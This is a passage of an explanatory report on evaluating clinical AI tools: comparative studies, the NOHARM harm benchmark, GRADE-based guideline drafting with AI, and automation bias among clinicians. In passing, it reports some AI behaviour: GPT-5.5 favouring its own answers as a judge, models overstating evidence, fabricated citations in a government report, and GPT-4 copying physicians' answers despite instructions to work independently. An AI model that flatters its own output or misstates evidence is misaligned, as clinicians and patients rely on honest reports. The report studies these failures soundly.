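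After a reviewer objected that no physician had judged any answers, the researchers added 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate Expert AI. Google's free AI Overview, which the team included as an everyday alternative, scored 3.27. The rates of harmful content and invented statements did not differ significantly between the systems.

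The second comparison favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compiled Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had produced each answer. For each pair, the physicians chose the better answer, or called a tie, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

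The researchers reported a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and called the other 40% a tie. These scores compare answers with each other, so a 25-point lead doesn't mean that OpenEvidence's answers were accurate 25% more often. When the researchers counted only answers that physicians rated "much better", its lead on accuracy fell to about 10 points.

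| | NYU study (the 100 real questions) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | NYU's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no reported matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
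| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, February 2026 | OpenEvidence, June 2026 |
| Access to the clinical tools | Website | Direct software connection (API) |
| Public data | Sample questions and the scoring guide | All questions, answers and ratings |

### Who paid for the studies

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for the second study, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors is affiliated with the company, and the statistician planned the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the rest, so familiarity may have helped it but doesn't explain the whole result.

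An earlier version of the NYU study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), lists the funding and disclosures. The US National Cancer Institute, a private foundation and the South Korean government funded the work. The senior author, Eric Oermann, consults for Google, which makes Gemini.

OpenEvidence has called on the journal to retract the NYU study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports the company's allegation that the authors had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that their paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann replied that the authors stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. The second criticism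 is fair because the researchers did not release all 100 questions.

### Why the results might differ

Newer general models can't explain why the two studies' results conflict. Two of the three general models were newer in the second study, which should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies, had the highest physician score in the first but lost to OpenEvidence in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but only the company could confirm this.

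The source of the questions probably affects the results. Clinicians may ask a general chatbot and a medical reference tool different kinds of question, and each study favoured the type of system its questions came from. But this can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led on those too, by 14 points for accuracy, whereas in the NYU study it trailed all three general models on HealthBench.

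The difference on HealthBench must therefore come from something else, such as the product version, the means of access or the grading. Bias among the LLM graders is an obvious possible explanation. When Feng and colleagues had their three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so LLM judges don't always mark it down. The criteria may have mattered more, since graders using a fixed list credit an answer for covering the listed points, while physicians comparing two answers can credit whatever seems useful.

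The physicians in the two studies also judged different qualities. OpenEvidence's lowest score at NYU was 2.84 for clarity. Feng and colleagues didn't ask about clarity, but they did ask about source quality, which was OpenEvidence's greatest strength. The graders in their main analysis saw the text of each answer without its citations, so the 39-point lead reflects how well sourced the answers seemed. Among physicians who could see the citations, the lead was 59 points.

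Neither study alone is a sound basis for choosing a product. The first was independent of the companies whose clinical tools it tested, while the second was larger, matched its graders to the questions and published its data.

### The NOHARM study

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026), measured potential harm to patients instead of preference. It started from 100 cases in which Stanford primary care doctors had asked a specialist for written advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Software then checked which of these actions each AI system recommended. Its judgements agreed with those of physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

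Across 20 general and medical LLMs and 4 clinical tools with retrieval, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. The software counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, so these figures aren't estimates of how many patients would be harmed.

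The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which supports Feng and colleagues' findings more than the NYU study's. Wu and two of the senior authors have paid consulting work with Google or Google DeepMind, but any bias from this would have favoured the general models. How the products were accessed again seemed to matter. Wherever the researchers could compare the two methods, typing cases in by hand gave worse results than using the API, although they ran the tests at slightly different times. The NYU team used the clinical tools' websites, which might explain part of those tools' low scores.

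Wu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, with changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an added irrelevant detail in the medical history. Every system did worse on these variants, but the clinical tools' performance fell less than that of the general models. In a separate randomised experiment, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than without it, but they often left out good advice that the AI had given them.

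Companies have publicised these results selectively. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that the company's tool ranked first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. The tool had the lowest rate of severe errors, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the four. In Doximity's own earlier survey, *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians preferred its tool more than twice as often as the alternative, but in 67% of the comparisons they rated the preferred answer as "nearly the same" or only a "bit better".

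### What these scores don't measure

An overall score can hide both of the errors that concern a reader of medical evidence. Suppose physicians compare the accuracy of 100 pairs of answers from two hypothetical tools. Tool A presents an association as a cause in 10 answers, and the physicians catch every error and prefer tool B in those pairs. They prefer tool A in 35 other pairs because it gives exact doses, and they call the remaining 55 ties. Tool A wins by 25 percentage points, the same lead that OpenEvidence had on accuracy, and the score doesn't show its 10 unsupported causal claims.

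Graders probably wouldn't always notice when an answer presents a cohort study's finding as cause and effect. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study typically spent about two minutes on a pair of answers, which is too little time to open a cited paper and find out how patients came to receive the treatment. A busy grader might even prefer the answer with the error, because "Drug X cuts heart attacks by a third" looks more useful than a careful sentence about a cohort study.

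The other tests have the same gap. A MedQA score shows only whether the system picked the right option. NOHARM checks whether the system recommended the right action, so a tool could get full credit for recommending a drug while overstating the evidence for it. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the NYU team assessed citations. The NYU team sorted the graders' comments on low-scoring answers into seven categories, including factual error, incomplete content and unsupported claim, but none was specific to causal claims or to findings extended to the wrong patients.

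*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of early studies, reports misreadings of correctly cited papers, which is a reason to check for these errors separately. In those studies, OpenEvidence did best on questions that guidelines answer directly and was less consistent on complex cases. It also tended to reinforce what clinicians had already decided, so a clinician who believes in a drug may be slow to question an overstated benefit.

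OpenEvidence has since added EvidenceGrade, which might help. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as using the GRADE framework to rate the quality of the literature. A low rating could warn a reader that the evidence is observational, but the reader would still have to notice that the answer says "reduces", which implies causation.

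### A test that a hospital can run

A hospital can test for the two errors directly with its own questions. The following design is untried but borrows from the studies above, and it has one set of questions about different patients and another about observational evidence.

The first set contains pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's age, pregnancy status or kidney function. Before anyone runs the tool, a specialist or pharmacist writes down how the answer should change. The examples below follow US guidance, and a hospital should check them against its own guidance. Kidney function is given as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse function.

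| Question | First patient | Second patient | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should I treat vaginal thrush? | Aged 28, not pregnant | Aged 28, 10 weeks pregnant | Oral fluconazole is an option only for the first patient |
| Can I start metformin for type 2 diabetes? | eGFR of 90 | eGFR of 25 | Yes for the first patient, no for the second |
| Should this patient, who has a raised risk of heart disease but no history of it, start daily aspirin? | Aged 52 | Aged 75 | An individual decision for the first patient, advice against starting for the second |
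| Can I start metformin for type 2 diabetes? | eGFR of 90 | eGFR of 80 | Nothing |

The last pair is a control. A tool that attaches a kidney warning to every answer would seem to do well on the second pair but would fail the control. About a quarter of the pairs should be controls.

A tool can give the right advice and still overstate what the evidence shows, so correct advice alone isn't enough to pass. The marker should open the main study cited for each answer and check whether it included patients like the one in the question. If it didn't, the answer should say so. For a 75-year-old woman with diabetes, an answer based on the invented study of drug X should mention that all the participants were 65 or younger.

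For the second set, the hospital needs questions whose best evidence is observational. It could model them on the 50 questions in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), which all suited a cohort study comparing two treatments and defined all four parts of PICO. It could also use the published questions from Real-POCQi, which include whether semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, is associated with a particular eye disease, and whether statins influence cognitive decline in older adults.

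Unlike "associated with", "influence" implies a cause, so it is worth asking each question in both forms. The strength of the answer's claim should depend on the evidence, not on the clinician's wording.

The marker gives each answer a yes or no on four points.

1. Does it say that the evidence is observational?
2. Do its verbs match what the studies can support?
3. Does it mention an important difference between the groups that could explain the result?
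4. Does it avoid advice that would make sense only if the treatment were the cause?

This set also needs controls, because a tool could otherwise pass by describing every result as an association. Good randomised trials should support the answers to about a quarter of the questions, and the tool should state those effects plainly.

Staff should run the test through the website or app that clinicians will use, since an API may give different answers. They should start a new conversation for each question, so that details about the first patient in a pair can't affect the answer about the second. Two clinicians should then mark the answers independently, without knowing which tool wrote them.

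With 30 pairs and 60 observational questions, each tool produces 120 answers. If marking takes 10 minutes per answer, each marker will need 20 hours per tool. That is a lot of work for a small hospital, so several hospitals could share the questions and the marking.

Even this much work gives only a rough estimate. If a tool presents an association as cause and effect in 6 of 60 answers, its true error rate could be from about 4% to 20%. The test can identify a tool that often makes these errors, but it can't reliably rank two good ones. The hospital should decide in advance what counts as a failure. It might reject any tool that even once recommends a drug known to be unsafe in pregnancy, but tolerate a few answers that leave out a confounder.

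The hospital should save every answer with its date, and repeat at least part of the test whenever the maker announces a new model. It should also keep the questions private, because a company that has seen them can adjust its product to answer them. Wu and colleagues withheld 70% of their cases for this reason.

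## Drafting clinical guidelines with AI

An AI tool can quote a guideline exactly and still mislead clinicians if the panel that wrote it presented an association as a cause. Panels use GRADE to guard against this. It separates how certain the evidence is from what clinicians should do about it, two judgements that an AI draft can easily conflate.

### Rating the evidence

A panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, because the evidence on heart attacks may be better than the evidence on bleeding. In GRADE, randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low, but versions differ on non-randomised trials. These trials start at low in Core GRADE, which Guyatt (2025) describes in The BMJ, and at high in NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*. A team that uses AI for ratings therefore has to tell it which version to follow.

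The panel then looks for five reasons to lower the rating. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, each can lower it by one or two levels.

| Reason | What the panel asks |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies have skewed the result? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree for no clear reason? |
| Imprecision | Does the confidence interval include effects that would lead to a different decision? |
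| Indirectness | Do the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question? |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results probably missing because nobody published them? |

It can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies. The three reasons are a large effect (usually at least a halving or doubling of the risk), a larger effect at higher doses, and confounding that would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

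Assessing indirectness is GRADE's main defence against scope inflation. The panel writes down the PICO of its own question and compares it with each study's. A mismatch alone isn't enough to lower the rating. As Guyatt explains in *Core GRADE 5*, the panel must judge how likely the size of the effect is to differ substantially. For example, a trial in adults may poorly predict the effect in children. An LLM can list the differences, but judging whether they matter takes knowledge of the disease and the drug.

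### Deciding what to recommend

High certainty doesn't automatically lead to a strong recommendation. A panel may be sure that a drug shortens a cold by two hours and causes nausea, but few people would want to take it.

In *Core GRADE 7* (2025), Guyatt explains that panels should start from evidence on what patients value and decide the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. They weigh benefits against harms and burdens, and may also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. A recommendation can be strong if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, but generally only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. Low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

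### Drug X before a panel

Suppose a panel's only evidence is the invented cohort study of 10,000 women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes. After adjusting for the frailty noted in medical records, the researchers report heart attacks in 4.4% of users and 5.7% of non-users over five years. That is 13 fewer per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 22. The panel wants to advise both women like these and people without diabetes.

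| | Women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes | People without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rating | Low, because this is a cohort study | Low |
| Risk of bias | No change, because the low start already allows for some unmeasured confounding | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change, because there is only one study | No change |
| Imprecision | No change, because the whole interval shows a reduction | No change |
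| Indirectness | No change | Down one level, because the drug may work differently without diabetes |
| Publication bias | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Reasons to raise | None, because the risk fell by less than half | None |
| Final rating | Low | Very low |

The imprecision row depends on the panel's advance decision to ask whether the drug reduces heart attacks at all. If the panel had decided that patients would care only about a reduction of at least 10 per 1,000, the interval would include effects too small to matter, and the rating for the women would fall to very low too.

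In this version of the example, the records missed half of the frail women and the drug has no effect. The panel may not know this, but a low rating allows for the possibility. If the panel discovers the gap, it should lower the rating again for risk of bias.

The next step is to weigh benefits against harms. Suppose, as before, that the drug causes serious bleeding in 5 of every 1,000 people. For the women studied, the possible benefit is 13 fewer heart attacks per 1,000, and reasonable patients could disagree about whether that is worth the risk of bleeding. Younger people without diabetes have a five-year risk of only 0.6%, so the same relative effect would prevent about 1 heart attack per 1,000 and cause 5 serious bleeds.

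Now suppose an AI tool drafts this recommendation: "Drug X should be offered to adults at risk of a heart attack." The word "should" makes it a strong recommendation, "adults" includes people nobody studied, and the advice makes sense only if the drug works. The evidence would allow something closer to this:

> We suggest considering drug X for women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes who would accept a risk of serious bleeding for a possible reduction in heart attacks (conditional recommendation, low certainty). We suggest not using it to prevent heart attacks in people without diabetes (conditional recommendation, very low certainty).

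Another panel might reasonably make no recommendation at all, or advise against the drug for everyone if it were expensive.

GRADE also has a standard vocabulary for describing effects, which *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* reproduces. A treatment "reduces" an outcome at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty, and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, it is "uncertain whether" the treatment reduces the outcome. An editor or LLM that deletes "may" to tighten a sentence therefore raises the apparent certainty by two levels.

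### Which steps panels give to AI

The early, repetitive steps of drafting guidelines are the most common candidates for AI. MDedge's *Large language models cut time cost guideline development* describes a test for an American Gastroenterological Association guideline on Crohn's disease, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro screened abstracts independently, as two human reviewers would. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* reports that, for the ARIA guidelines, researchers found 37 questions among 3,975 popular Google searches. The panel hadn't thought of 22 of them, but eventually prioritised only 2.

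Rating the certainty of evidence is harder to hand over to AI. Guyatt, who is helping to build a tool for it, says a person still has to specify inputs such as the PICO question, the source of the baseline risk, the smallest important difference for every outcome, and the subgroups to examine. He thinks the next stage, which combines certainty with values, feasibility, costs and equity, is well beyond current AI.

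The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the GRADE method, is building an official tool called GRADErater. It applies explicit decision rules under human oversight, and generative AI features are to come later (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). A first version exists, but the group hasn't formally approved it. Fixed rules let a panel member who disagrees with a rating find the rule that produced it.

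### How closely AI matches the experts

The most detailed recent test is of GUIDE (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system that covers the whole process from question to draft recommendation. Two LLMs, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, do most steps in parallel. A third component compares their outputs and calls in a human expert when they disagree. The researchers ran GUIDE on 12 review questions from NICE's eye guidelines and compared the results with NICE's own, then repeated the test with GPT-4.1 alone.

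| Agreement with NICE | GUIDE with experts | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data extracted from studies | 98% | 85% |
| Risk-of-bias ratings | 83% | 70% |
| Overall certainty ratings | 86% | 69% |
| Draft recommendations "exactly consistent" | 83% | 50% |

Of GUIDE's draft recommendations, 92% were fully or partly consistent with NICE's. On 20 questions from other specialties, GUIDE's output agreed with 82% of the certainty ratings and 90% of the recommendations.

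These figures probably overstate the system's performance. Each step started from NICE's own materials, so errors couldn't carry over from one step to the next, and the models may have seen the published guidelines in training. The second column gives results without the experts, the second model or the automatic reviewer, so it doesn't show how much the experts alone contributed. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better alone.

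GPT-4.1 sometimes rated a trial as having a low risk of bias in how it concealed the next patient's treatment solely because the paper contained the word "sealed". Experts noticed that the paper lacked the details needed to justify that rating.

GUIDE would also give no warning if both models omitted the same number, such as drug X's adjusted result, because the reviewer reacted only when the two models' outputs differed. In the eye guidelines, every remaining extraction error was a missing number that neither expert nor software noticed. In the other specialties, the share of missing data rose from 2% to 19%.

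Lin and colleagues ran the system from start to finish on six questions from newer NICE guidelines, to test it without help from training data. Specialists judged that all its recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out strength inflation, because "offer" and "consider" also point in the same direction.

They also used GUIDE to update a question from NICE's 2017 cataract guideline about multifocal lenses, which let patients see both near and far after surgery. A separate group did the same work without GUIDE. Both groups replaced the "do not offer" recommendation with a conditional recommendation to consider the lenses. With GUIDE, the work took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of experts' time. Without it, screening, extraction and rating took 138 hours, and the group's committee then deliberated over three days.

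Fifteen cataract specialists rated the recommendations without knowing where they came from. Ten agreed with the GUIDE version and 11 with the human one. With so few raters, the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable difference in quality.

GUIDE saved time partly by using AI in place of people who are supposed to be on a guideline panel. Its panel had two human specialists and six AI members, including one virtual patient. An LLM can guess what patients care about, but a panel needs to hear from patients or consult research on their preferences. GUIDE also left costs out of its list of outcomes until the experts added them.

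Other tests give lower or less certain figures:

- *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared a rule-based tool with human ratings in 115 Cochrane reviews. They agreed on 63.2%, with a kappa of 0.44.
- *Concordance Between Clinical Practice Recommendations Generated by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the papers behind a Spanish guideline on recovery after surgery. Its drafts scored 0.61 to 0.69 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and surplus recommendations. The model wrote between 3 and 8 recommendations per topic, however many the panel had written.
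- Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Recommendations With Large Language Models*, tested five older models on six recommendations. Average consistency ranged from 50% to 91.7%.

An agreement figure doesn't show whether a tool rated evidence too high or too low, and that direction matters most to a guideline panel. Overrating weak evidence does more harm than being too cautious by the same amount.

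Some evidence suggests that LLMs lean towards the first error. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) had a model score the evidence behind American heart guidelines from 1 to 5. The best evidence, from strong trials, scored about 4.1 to 4.2, while limited data and expert opinion scored 3.6 to 3.8. The model ranked the evidence correctly but scored the weakest only slightly below the strongest.

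In the parastomal hernia experiment, GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert panel on most of the nine questions. But where the panel had declined to recommend either keyhole or open surgery, the model suggested keyhole surgery for suitable patients, based on registry and cohort data. It also strongly recommended against one type of mesh, on which the panel had taken no position, because of poor results in a long-term series. The experiment covers only one condition, and the model had read the panel's guideline, which should have made agreement easier. Panels should still look for disagreements like these, because the model turned weak observational evidence into advice.

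### Principles and a record of changes

The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 organisations that develop guidelines, has published principles for using AI in this work, much as RAISE has for reviews. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, list eight: transparency, preplanning, additionality (AI should add something useful to the process), credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Panels will also need people who understand AI, money to use it properly and a structured way to report its use.

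The principles are deliberately general and don't explain how to use particular tools. NICE's 2024 statement covers the evidence that NICE's evaluation programmes consider, but not how NICE committees draft guidelines. A panel therefore has to choose its own checks on wording.

One good way to meet the transparency principle is to keep every version of a claim as it is edited. For drug X, the record might look like this:

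| Version | Wording | Origin and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 4.4% of users and 5.7% of non-users had a heart attack, after adjustment for recorded frailty | Page number in the paper, with the passages on how women came to take the drug and who they were |
| AI summary | "Drug X reduces heart attacks by 22%" | Model, version, prompt and date |
| Corrected summary | "Drug X may reduce heart attacks in women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes" | Named reviewer: cohort study, low certainty |
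| AI draft | "Drug X should be offered to adults at risk of a heart attack" | Model, version, prompt and date |
| Final recommendation | "Consider drug X for women aged 50 to 65 with type 2 diabetes…" | Panel: low certainty, bleeding, no data on people without diabetes |

The panel should attach its GRADE table and give a reason for every row, including those it left unchanged. Readers who think "consider" is too weak or too strong can then find the specific judgement they disagree with. The panel can also use the table to count how often AI drafts were too firm or too broad, which would be more useful than an overall agreement score.

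### The 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a US government commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. The report, a policy document rather than a clinical guideline, cited more than 500 sources. A week later, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of them did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as an author of a cited paper on anxiety in adolescents, said she had not written it.

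The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government posted a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some references contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. This suggests that someone used AI to gather references, though it doesn't show how much of the report AI wrote.

Looking up each reference in PubMed or Crossref would have caught the invented papers.

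That check would not have caught every error. The report also cited a real study of light from screens as evidence about children, but one of its authors, Mariana Figueiro, told NOTUS that the participants were college students. To catch this, someone would have had to open the paper and see that it didn't study children.

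## How well human checking works

Most rules for using AI in medical evidence, including Cochrane's requirement for human oversight, rely at least partly on people to notice errors like the one about screens and children. In experiments, people catch many AI errors but miss many others, and how they check affects how many they catch.

A reviewer may compare every AI output with its source, or only a sample of them. The AI may instead check work that a person has already done. A clinician with a patient in the room may only glance at the citations. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

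### How much people miss without AI

People make many errors when working without AI. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial in which single screeners reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while pairs missed 3%. If two screeners' errors were independent, a pair would miss about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), so a second human screener seems to add nearly as much protection as a fully independent one would.

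The trial recruited its screeners from an online crowd, and experienced reviewers may do better. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review of such comparisons, which found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). Missed studies don't always change the conclusions. In one study, single screening substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 cases, while in another it changed none.

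### A person reads every output

The best evidence on full checking comes from an experiment that Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran inside six ongoing systematic reviews, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. For 63 studies, one group of reviewers extracted the data in the usual way, while in the other group an LLM (one of three versions of Claude) drafted the extraction and a person verified it. Assessors who didn't know which method had produced each entry then judged 9,341 data items.

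| | AI draft checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the reported data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checked AI output was about as good as human work, and the AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. However, 9% of the entries were still wrong or missing. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, and missing an exclusion criterion can lead to scope inflation.

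The experiment had no group with unchecked AI output, so it can't show how many errors the checkers caught. It also used old versions of Claude, and newer ones may make fewer errors for checkers to find.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers extracted data with and without an AI draft. Their accuracy was 85% with the draft and 80% without it, and the average time per task fell from 114 seconds to 83. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* found that people working with AI did better and finished sooner, but it also had only two participants.

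Time saved is an ambiguous result because very quick checking can mean either that the tool is good or that the checker has stopped looking for errors. Only a count of the remaining errors can show which. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, which tested an automated tool from before the era of LLMs, found that reviewers needed a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to correct the tool's version. Verifying a colleague's extraction took only 8.0 minutes. A poor tool therefore saves little time if the checker is thorough.

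### A person checks a sample

Suppose an AI tool drafts a summary with 200 claims, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer picks 20 claims at random and compares each with its source. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 errors is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.34

Even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong with the sample about one time in three. A checker who notices only 70% of the errors in the sample would find nothing almost half the time.

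The next table shows what different amounts of checking would achieve on average if people who check a sample catch every error in it and people who read everything catch 70% of errors.

| Check | Claims read | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 20 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Random sample of 60 | 60 | 3 | 7 |
| One full reading | 200 | 7 | 3 |
| Two full readings, with independent misses | 400 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

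Checking a sample of claims helps estimate how bad a draft is, but it can correct only the errors found in the sample. A team that samples should decide in advance what to do if the result is bad. If it checks 20 claims out of 200, a sensible rule is to check all 200 after finding one serious error.

The last row is optimistic, because if neither reader opens the methods section, both will overlook the same omitted patient groups.

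### AI as second reviewer

A person can also do the work first and have the AI look for mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that an AI screener could find some of the studies that a single person would miss. In a review with 100 eligible studies, the person would miss 13. An AI that misses 10% of eligible studies, independently of the person, would find about 12 of those 13.

The person still has to accept the AI's correction. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on dermatology questions in which physicians who had answered wrongly adopted the AI's correct answer only 64% of the time. If screeners accepted corrections at the same rate, they would accept about 8 of the 12, and the review would still lose 5 studies. A team can avoid losing studies this way by sending every record that either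 reviewer includes to full-text screening.

There is good evidence that AI extracts data quickly, but less evidence that it catches human errors. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that the model took 3.5 hours to extract data from 11 papers, compared with 25–30 hours for people. That study and *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* both treated human extraction as the correct answer, so an AI that caught a human error would be marked wrong.

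More direct evidence comes from patients' records. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, an AI tool and human reviewers looked for details such as complications after eye surgery. When they disagreed about complications, the tool was right 78% of the time, often because the patient had made many visits and the reviewers had overlooked something. Research papers differ from patients' records, but they are also long texts in which important details are easy to miss.

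### What wrong advice does to clinicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see the original advice, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

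Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases had flawed advice, the effect on those cases may have been about twice as large. Using the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult it.

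The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect physicians from flawed AI advice. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Explanations may not protect physicians either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy even when the AI gave visual explanations.

### Glancing at citations

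Chanda and colleagues tested the effect of citations on 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

The results differed sharply according to whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the AI's answer.

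| | Citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, that answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none. But when a wrong answer came with a convincing citation, most physicians gave up a correct answer for it. A causal upgrade, in which a summary turns an association into a causal claim, is likely to be this kind of error, because a real cohort study with the right numbers looks like good support for "Drug X cuts heart attacks".

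The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged for themselves whether the citations supported the answer, and some may have approved a citation because they already found the answer persuasive. However, they had to rate every source, which is more than a clinician in a hurry would do.

Other experiments with citations have measured opinions instead of how many errors people caught. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows a preview of the source text beside each reference. Over ten rounds of cancer cases, UroBot scored 84% for how easily they could verify its sources, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. It scored 73% for correct recommendations, compared with ChatGPT's 50%. The researchers didn't test whether the previews helped the urologists notice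 UroBot's wrong recommendations.

OpenTrain, a website that summarises AI papers, describes a larger trial with 356 clinicians. Splitting an answer into single claims, each with a link to a guideline, raised the proportion of clinicians who trusted it from 27% to 67%. More trust is an improvement only if the answers are accurate. Given the dermatology results, a hospital should want to know how often clinicians reject a wrong answer that has a link beside it.

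### Four ways to improve checking

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working through each case themselves. Those who worked alone first averaged 82% and those who saw the AI first averaged 85%, but the difference was not significant. Those who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

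That trial included no deliberate errors, so it is a poor test of how well people resist bad advice. The dermatologists had also answered first, and most of them still yielded to a wrong answer with a plausible citation. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when physicians pasted their own answers into the chat, the AI seemed to copy from them, despite instructions to work independently. Someone checking a summary can still note the study's design and patients before reading the AI's version, but should keep those notes out of the prompt.

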